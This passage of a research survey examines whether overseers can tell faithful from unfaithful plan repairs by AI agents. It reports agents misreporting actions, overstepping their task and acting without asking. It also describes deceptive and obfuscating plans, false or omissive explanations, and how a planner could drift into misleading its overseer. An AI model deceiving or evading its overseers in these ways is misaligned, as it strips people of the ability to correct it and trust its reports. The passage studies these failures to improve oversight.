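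People find this judgement hard too. Two people independently examined 100 of the household attempts and marked whether the agent had kept its plan. Their agreement was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). Even attentive overseers could disagree just as much about whether a repair still counts as the plan.

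Oota and colleagues also built programs that control execution according to the type of plan. With one type, the agent revises the remaining steps after each result, while with another it follows a fixed list. On household chores, the revisable plans succeeded more often with all three models (63% against 56% with DeepSeek-V4), but on software bugs they did worse with two of the three. The researchers treat both types as preserving the plan's structure by design. But an overseer who approved the original steps of a revisable plan could see the agent carry out different ones.

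None of the seven models in these two studies was among the most capable of 2026, so stronger agents may depart from plans less often or for better reasons.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, for users' descriptions of agent failures. They listed the failure types in 120 posts that described a failure, then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 excerpts describing a failure, in 4,367 posts. On 95 posts that people had also labeled, the model's labels were right 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures.

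These categories matter most for plan repair:

| Category | What the agent does | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected course, such as a plan set with the user | 763 | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports actions it didn't take | 679 | 10.3% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
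| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Environment adaptation failure | Keeps to a plan that events have invalidated | 35 | 0.5% |

The 11.5% is a share of the reported failures, not of agent runs. The category also covers cases where the user expected a certain course without having agreed on one. And because people post about the changes they notice and dislike, the data leaves out changes that nobody spotted or that everyone was happy with.

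Users complained about departures from the expected course roughly 22 times as often as about an agent's failure to adapt. This doesn't show that they prefer agents that never repair their plans, because an agent that keeps following a broken plan probably loops or stops early, and complaints about that would fall under another category. The largest category in the taxonomy, with 15.4% of excerpts, is agents that keep running without making progress.

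The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, the failures that users rated more serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The serious, hard-to-notice failures included reporting actions that never happened and acting without asking.

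These are participants' expectations, and nobody tested whether they would actually notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but that could be a selection effect, because users who missed a failure wouldn't know they had experienced it. Memory is also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure before reading the scenarios. Some had changed their habits because of failures. One now reads every code change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

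### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured noticing directly. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it properly. People checked less when the stakes were low, they were in a hurry, or the tool had been right several times in a row. Some did this deliberately, while others realized it only afterwards. Several kept sending replies such as "yes" or "this did not work, fix this" without thinking about the content. Approving each step of a repair could become a similar habit.

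The experiment had 36 participants, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. They had a brief listing every requirement, and could read, edit and run the agent's code or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, and the researchers had told them that this check covered only basic functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had a silent flaw, which broke a requirement but didn't make the check fail. In the other two it had a visible flaw, which made the check fail with a comment pointing to the problem.

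Participants readily spotted the visible flaws but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent flaws for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the flaw, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They hadn't stopped checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached in the silent-flaw tasks | Tasks out of 71 |
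|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the flaw | 26 |

Participants fixed another two flaws without a targeted test. Many of the other participants reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it totalled a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

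Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing when they caught the flaw (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Smart glasses recorded fewer fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, in tasks where people caught the flaw (147 a minute against 167). But the 16 people who caught one flaw and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute in the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish the two outcomes. An interface therefore couldn't use general eye movements to tell whether an overseer had really examined a repair.

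A visible failure may sharpen people's attention for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had done. Practice and suspicion could each explain part of this improvement, as one participant said that the results had made them look for a trap.

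Like the automatic check, the hospital robot's log shows the same result after every repair, so an overseer who reads it can't tell how the repairs differ. Asking who signed for the samples would reveal the difference.

The comparison is limited because the participants judged flawed code, not a changed plan. An overseer may find a change easier to spot because they can compare it with the old steps. It could also be harder to spot, because the programmers had a complete list of requirements, whereas the hospital overseer never wrote down that the pharmacist mattered. The share of flaws fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate depends on the flaws the researchers chose.

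### Putting every revision on screen

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem through the interface of Plover, a system that carries out tasks on a computer screen by clicking and typing, and displays its plan throughout. Plover divides the plan at time *t* into completed steps C*ₜ* and pending steps U*ₜ*. A revision may change the pending steps but must satisfy C*ₜ*₊₁ = C*ₜ*, so the system can't change its record of completed steps.

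In Plover, either the user or the system can start a revision. When a user sees a mistake, they can edit the plan, type an instruction, or draw on a screenshot to mark the right target. Plover then shows the proposed plan beside the current one with a summary of the differences, and acts on the new plan only after the user approves it. The system can start a revision itself when it appears to be stuck, which it judges by repeated actions together with a screen that hardly changes, since either alone could be an ordinary retry or a wait. It then marks the step as failed and inserts a recovery step with a short reason. A timeline keeps every version of the plan and what prompted it.

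This combines several of the five approaches. The side-by-side view contrasts the new plan with the previous one, and the reason for a recovery step can tell the user about a disruption. The rule about completed steps offers less stability than it might seem to, because Plover allows a "full replan" of everything still pending. Early in a task, almost the whole approved plan can change.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 computer tasks that an earlier agent had failed. Plover completed 12 of them on its own. The first author then reran the other 26 and stepped in where needed, about twice per task. Seventeen of these succeeded completely and six partially. They describe this as an upper bound on what the approach can recover, since an expert made the corrections. They also did not rerun the 26 tasks without help, and agents' results vary between runs, so some of the 23 improvements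 might have happened anyway.

Local repair couldn't fix the remaining three failures. In two of them, errors in a poor initial plan had spread through later steps, so correcting one step at a time couldn't restore the whole plan.

In a separate test, Plover worked without a user on 25 tasks that the researchers had reconstructed from recorded sequences of actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its plans scored 0.97 for having steps the system could carry out, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of the recorded sequence and 0.41 for matching their order. An overseer who approved such a plan step by step could find every step reasonable and still end up with a procedure different from the recorded one.

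Plover's automatic detection looks for an agent that has stopped making progress, so it can't catch one that types a value into the wrong box, changes the screen and moves on. As with any other agent, the user has to notice the mistake. The evaluation didn't test whether ordinary users would, and the six people in the earlier design study tried only a prototype. Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes users know roughly how the task should go, and that a visible plan may make people accept progress too readily.

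### Departures that are not repairs

A repair responds to a plan that has broken, but many of the changes in these studies are not repairs. When GPT-5 mini skips a test because the bug is easy, it is taking a shortcut, which may be a good one. When an agent drops a step that has become impossible, it is repairing the plan. The measures in both studies of plan-following lower the score in either case, and neither study required the agent to announce the change. The Reddit complaints also mix shortcuts with repairs. In the itinerary-repair study, by contrast, the researchers caused every disruption, so they knew which changes were repairs.

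An overseer needs to respond differently to a shortcut than to a repair. If the agent took an unannounced shortcut, the overseer has to ask whether it had permission to change anything. If it made a repair, the overseer needs to know the reason before judging whether the new steps keep what they meant to approve. When the agent announces neither, the overseer has to discover the change before asking which it is, unless someone has set up checks that don't depend on what the overseer sees.

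None of the five studies measured whether people who had approved a plan could recognize a faithful repair of it as faithful. Testing this would require measuring how often they accept unfaithful repairs and how often they reject faithful ones. The 43 missed code flaws out of 71 are a rough counterpart to the first error rate. The second matters just as much, because an overseer who rejected every change would never accept an unfaithful repair but would leave the executor stuck whenever a plan broke.

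The proposed experiment with four hospital repairs could measure both whether participants notice a change and whether they judge it correctly, if the researchers told only half of them about the change. The others would see the robot's finished log and have to find the change themselves. If they accepted more unfaithful repairs than the first group, the difference would come from failing to notice, while the first group's errors would come from misjudging a change they knew about. Since the brief tells participants what they want from the delivery, the researchers could score the answers without annotators, who agreed only weakly about which agents had kept their plans.

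## Can a repair look faithful without being faithful?

An overseer who notices every change can still mistake an unfaithful repair for a faithful one, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital overseer wanted the samples delivered cold to any qualified member of the pharmacy staff. The overseer follows the robot's position on a map and reads the final log entry, but hasn't been told that the pharmacist is out.

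| | Overseer thinks it is faithful | Overseer thinks it is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A: hand over to the duty nurse | C: store in the ward fridge and return later |
| Unfaithful | B: leave on the pharmacy counter | Return the samples to the ward for good |

On the map, A and B look like the approved plan because the robot stops at the pharmacy and drives on to the records office. C looks like an abandoned delivery. The overseer therefore accepts an unfaithful repair (B) and rejects a faithful one (C). If the overseer had meant the pharmacist to take the samples personally, A would be unfaithful too, and the overseer would still accept it.

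### Acceptance and judgement

A method that makes every repair look more faithful leads overseers to reject fewer faithful repairs but accept more unfaithful ones. In this invented example, overseers judge 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful repairs under three conditions: with no help, with a reassuring message attached to every repair, and with a record of who received the samples.

| Help given (invented numbers) | Faithful repairs accepted | Unfaithful repairs accepted | Correct judgements out of 200 | d′ |
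|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.09 |
| Reassuring message | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.09 |
| Record of who received the samples | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. It is

d′ = z(share of faithful repairs accepted) − z(share of unfaithful repairs accepted)

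where z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The message raises total acceptances from 80 to 120 without making overseers any better at telling the repairs apart. The record raises them only to 100, so a study that counted acceptances would favour the message.

Overall accuracy can mislead as well. If 180 of the 200 repairs were faithful, the message would raise correct judgements from 124 to 156, even though overseers would accept eight of the 20 unfaithful repairs instead of four. A fair test therefore has to report separately how often overseers reject faithful repairs and how often they accept unfaithful ones. The 2018 map study of explanations couldn't do this because it included no faulty plans.

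### One mental model, two uses

To make a repair recognizable, the executor needs a model of what the overseer sees and how they interpret it. The same model can help it mislead them. Sreedharan and colleagues describe three ways to use a model of an observer who is trying to work out the robot's goal:

- A legible plan makes the true goal stand out.
- An obfuscating plan keeps at least *k* goals possible, so an observer who considers them equally likely has at most a 1/*k* chance of guessing the true one.
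- A deceptive plan makes a decoy goal look more likely than the true one.

Deception is harder when the observer sees everything. As the robot approaches its true goal, that goal eventually becomes the most likely one.

A plan can also reveal its goal to one observer but not to another. In the book's example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friendly observer knows the pair, while the adversary still has six possibilities. If it loads one from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possibilities.

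The researchers score a plan by taking the number of goals the adversary still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend still considers possible, and dividing by the total number of goals minus one. Loading both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and loading one from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

These methods are for robots that face adversaries, but an overseer who reads only the hospital robot's log is in much the same position as the truck's adversary, because the log entry is the same after every repair. If a designer penalized the robot whenever the overseer objected to a repair, the counter repair would score better than the trip to the ward fridge, because the overseer never objects to it. The planner would then favour a misleading repair even though nobody had designed it to deceive.

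### Explanations that are not true

The same applies to explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could deceive people if model reconciliation no longer had to match the planner's own model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how it could run the same search but make any change to the person's mental model, true or false. Allowing false changes gives the planner many more options to consider, so telling the truth may take less computation.

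A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. To understand the fridge repair, an overseer who thinks nurses may sign for samples needs to know both that the pharmacist is out and that nurses can't sign. The robot could instead say, falsely, that the whole pharmacy is closed until one o'clock. The overseer would accept a faithful repair after one message, but might also send patients away from an open pharmacy.

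The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives an example even closer to plan repair. A robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. The owner has as many cups as before, so the repair may be acceptable, but the explanation hides that the robot breaks things.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people recruited online whether they would accept untruths of this kind. Participants imagined a search-and-rescue team in a damaged building and rated statements such as "It is fine to provide this untrue information". Forty-nine judged a person misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot misleading a human, and 48 judged a person misleading a robot. The second case is the closest to an overseer's situation.

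One question was about belief shaping, in which one teammate falsely reports that an area is clear so that the other will search elsewhere. Participants split into those for and those against, with no significant difference between the groups. They were more receptive to a white lie that explained a roundabout route by naming one blocked door instead of several piles of rubble. About 60% of those who imagined misleading a robot approved of this lie. When participants learned that the deceived teammate would probably find out, approval of the white lie disappeared in both groups where that teammate was human.

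People were much more comfortable with a true explanation that the robot hadn't used in its planning. Over half approved when a person gave such an explanation, and support was about 10 points higher when a robot did. This matters for repairs because an executor may find a repair by search and then justify it with a simpler argument.

Sreedharan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the same two researchers for the claim that lay people seem open to deception that is guaranteed to help the team. That guarantee is important because the 2018 questions stated the benefit as a fact, whereas a real executor may have a faulty sensor or have overlooked something. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a robot more harshly for a harmful lie than for an honest mistake.

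### When the expected repair does harm

An executor can also mislead an overseer by doing what they expect. Under the fourth view, an overseer who didn't know that the samples must stay cold expected the robot to wait an hour at the pharmacy. If it did, the pharmacist would receive the samples, as approved, but they would have spoiled. If the model penalizes spoilage instead of treating it as a failure, an explicable planner that gives enough weight to expectations will choose to wait.

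Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot passing a box to a person who expects it at a nearby spot, next to a cup. If the cup is full, the robot could knock it over and cause an electric shock, but the person may not be able to see whether it is full. Their method limits how much the robot can give up to meet expectations. It looks for a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every state, which

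maximizes V_H^π(*s*), subject to V_R^π(*s*) ≥ δ · V_R*(*s*) in every state *s*

V_H^π(*s*) is the total reward the human would expect from following the policy from state *s*, and V_R^π(*s*) is the total expected under the robot's own model. V_R* is the best total the robot could achieve. The designer sets δ, between 0 and 1, to limit how much of that best total the robot may give up. At δ = 0.9, it may give up at most a tenth. The limit applies in every state, so it still holds after a disruption leaves the robot somewhere unexpected, provided that the robot's model describes the new situation correctly.

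Hanni and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a physical robot:

| Task | Robot's best plan | What the human expects | Plan within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking beside a cliff (δ = 0.95) | Walk along the edge | Stay as far from the edge as possible | Keep some distance from the edge |
| Collecting coins near a monster (δ = 0.90) | Take both coins, staying close to the monster | Take one coin and keep away | Take both coins, keeping more distance |
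| Bringing a napkin (δ = 0.85) | Put it by a vase, far from the user | Put it beside her plate, despite the vase | Drive round to her side, then put it there |
| Bringing a napkin (δ = 0.80) | Same | Same | Move the vase, then put it there |

In the cliff and monster tasks, the human thought the situation was more dangerous than it was, so the limit prevented excessive caution. Only in the napkin task could meeting the human's expectation cause harm, because reaching past the vase could have spilled its water. No people rated the plans. The researchers wrote the human's model themselves and assumed that people expect whatever gives the highest reward in that model.

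They also assumed that unsafe behaviour has a low return, but an average can hide a low return that occurs rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's safest spot for the box gives a return of 100. The expected spot also gives 100, except for a 4% chance of a spill, which gives −200. Its average is 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 200 = 88, so a limit of δ = 0.85 would allow it. In a follow-up, Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) measure safety costs separately from the task reward, but their guarantee still covers only the average cost.

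The limit also depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a plan can satisfy a cost limit in a model that predicts the cost wrongly or leaves out a relevant harm. The hospital robot's goal requires only that the samples be delivered, so the counter repair has the best possible return and passes at any δ. A limit in the executor's model protects overseers from their own mistaken expectations, but not from the executor's misunderstanding of what they want.

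### True explanations can still mislead

One response is to allow only explanations that are true in the executor's model. This rules out the story about the dirty cup, but not misleading omissions. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission, because it may rely on the person's false beliefs to stay short.

Suppose the overseer wants a member of staff to receive the samples and wrongly believes that someone is always at the pharmacy counter. If they know the pharmacist is out, the counter repair already looks optimal to them, so the smallest complete explanation is no explanation. A monotonic explanation, however, must hold up as the overseer learns more. The repair would fail by their standards if they later learned that the counter was unattended, so the robot would have to tell them at the start that its goal doesn't require a member of staff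 to receive the samples. This would expose the misunderstanding, but only if the robot knows that the overseer's goal differs from its own.

The overseer also needs a way to reject the executor's version of the facts. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant that lets firefighting commanders accept or refuse each correction separately. In their example, RADAR's plan includes unexpected steps to alert the fire chief. RADAR explains that the chief must be alerted before the commander sends out either rescuers or large fire engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but refuses it for the engines, so RADAR changes its own model and makes a new plan.

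### Checking the result instead of the plan

Another answer is to check what the overseer cared about without relying on how the plan looks or what the executor reports. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that carries out tasks by operating applications on a screen. For example, postponing a briefing by a day must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but not a flight booking.

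TaskVM represents the task as a contract with three parts: the desired state, the facts to preserve and the state it currently observes. The task is valid only if the observed state satisfies the other two parts. The steps can change as long as the contract holds.

A separate verifier checks this from fresh screenshots, without the conversation history of the agent that carries out the task, so the agent can't certify its own work. In the experiments, however, both ran on the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could misread a screen in the same way. TaskVM also labels actions as reversible, irreversible or compensatable. A compensatable action is one that a later action can make up for, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message.

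The researchers compared TaskVM with two agents running on the same model, one that acted directly from screenshots and one that wrote a plan first. A separate program with access to the applications' true state checked the results on 36 tasks.

| System | Tasks that passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87% | 5.5 hours |
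| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 76% | 2.5 hours |
| Planning agent | 17 of 36 | 74% | 1.9 hours |

The direct agent often stopped before an application had saved its changes. The planning agent altered neighbouring form fields when it replanned, which an overseer comparing lists of steps would miss. But a lead of three tasks out of 36 could easily be chance. In another run, in which the agents also had procedural instructions, TaskVM beat the direct agent by 5.7 percentage points on a related measure, but the lower confidence bound put it 8.6 points behind. TaskVM also failed at least one check in 15 of the 36 tasks, so a contract and a verifier don't guarantee that the agent will honour the contract.

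Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise recorded runs with TaskVM and with a chat interface. The agent's recorded steps and errors were the same in both. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Both differences were significant. But their interventions achieved the intended result in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. They answered more questions about the state of the applications correctly with TaskVM (85% against 73%), but only eight people had results for both interfaces, and for them the difference wasn't significant.

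Higher trust may be reasonable if an interface gives people better tools, but trust is closer to acceptance than to judgement. The intervention results are also odd, because no participant succeeded with both interfaces, although about nine would have if the two outcomes were independent. The researchers attribute this split to individual behaviour, but the task or its order may explain it instead, so we can learn little about either interface from the equal totals.

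For the hospital robot, the contract could require that pharmacy staff have signed for the samples and that the samples have stayed cold. A verifier that read the pharmacy's register and a temperature sensor, instead of the robot's log, would fail the counter repair even if it looked normal on the map and pass the fridge repair even if it looked odd. It could therefore reduce both errors. But the contract has the same weakness as a list of commitments, because the counter repair would pass if the contract required only "samples delivered". When the overseer approves the plan, the executor could ask who may receive the samples.
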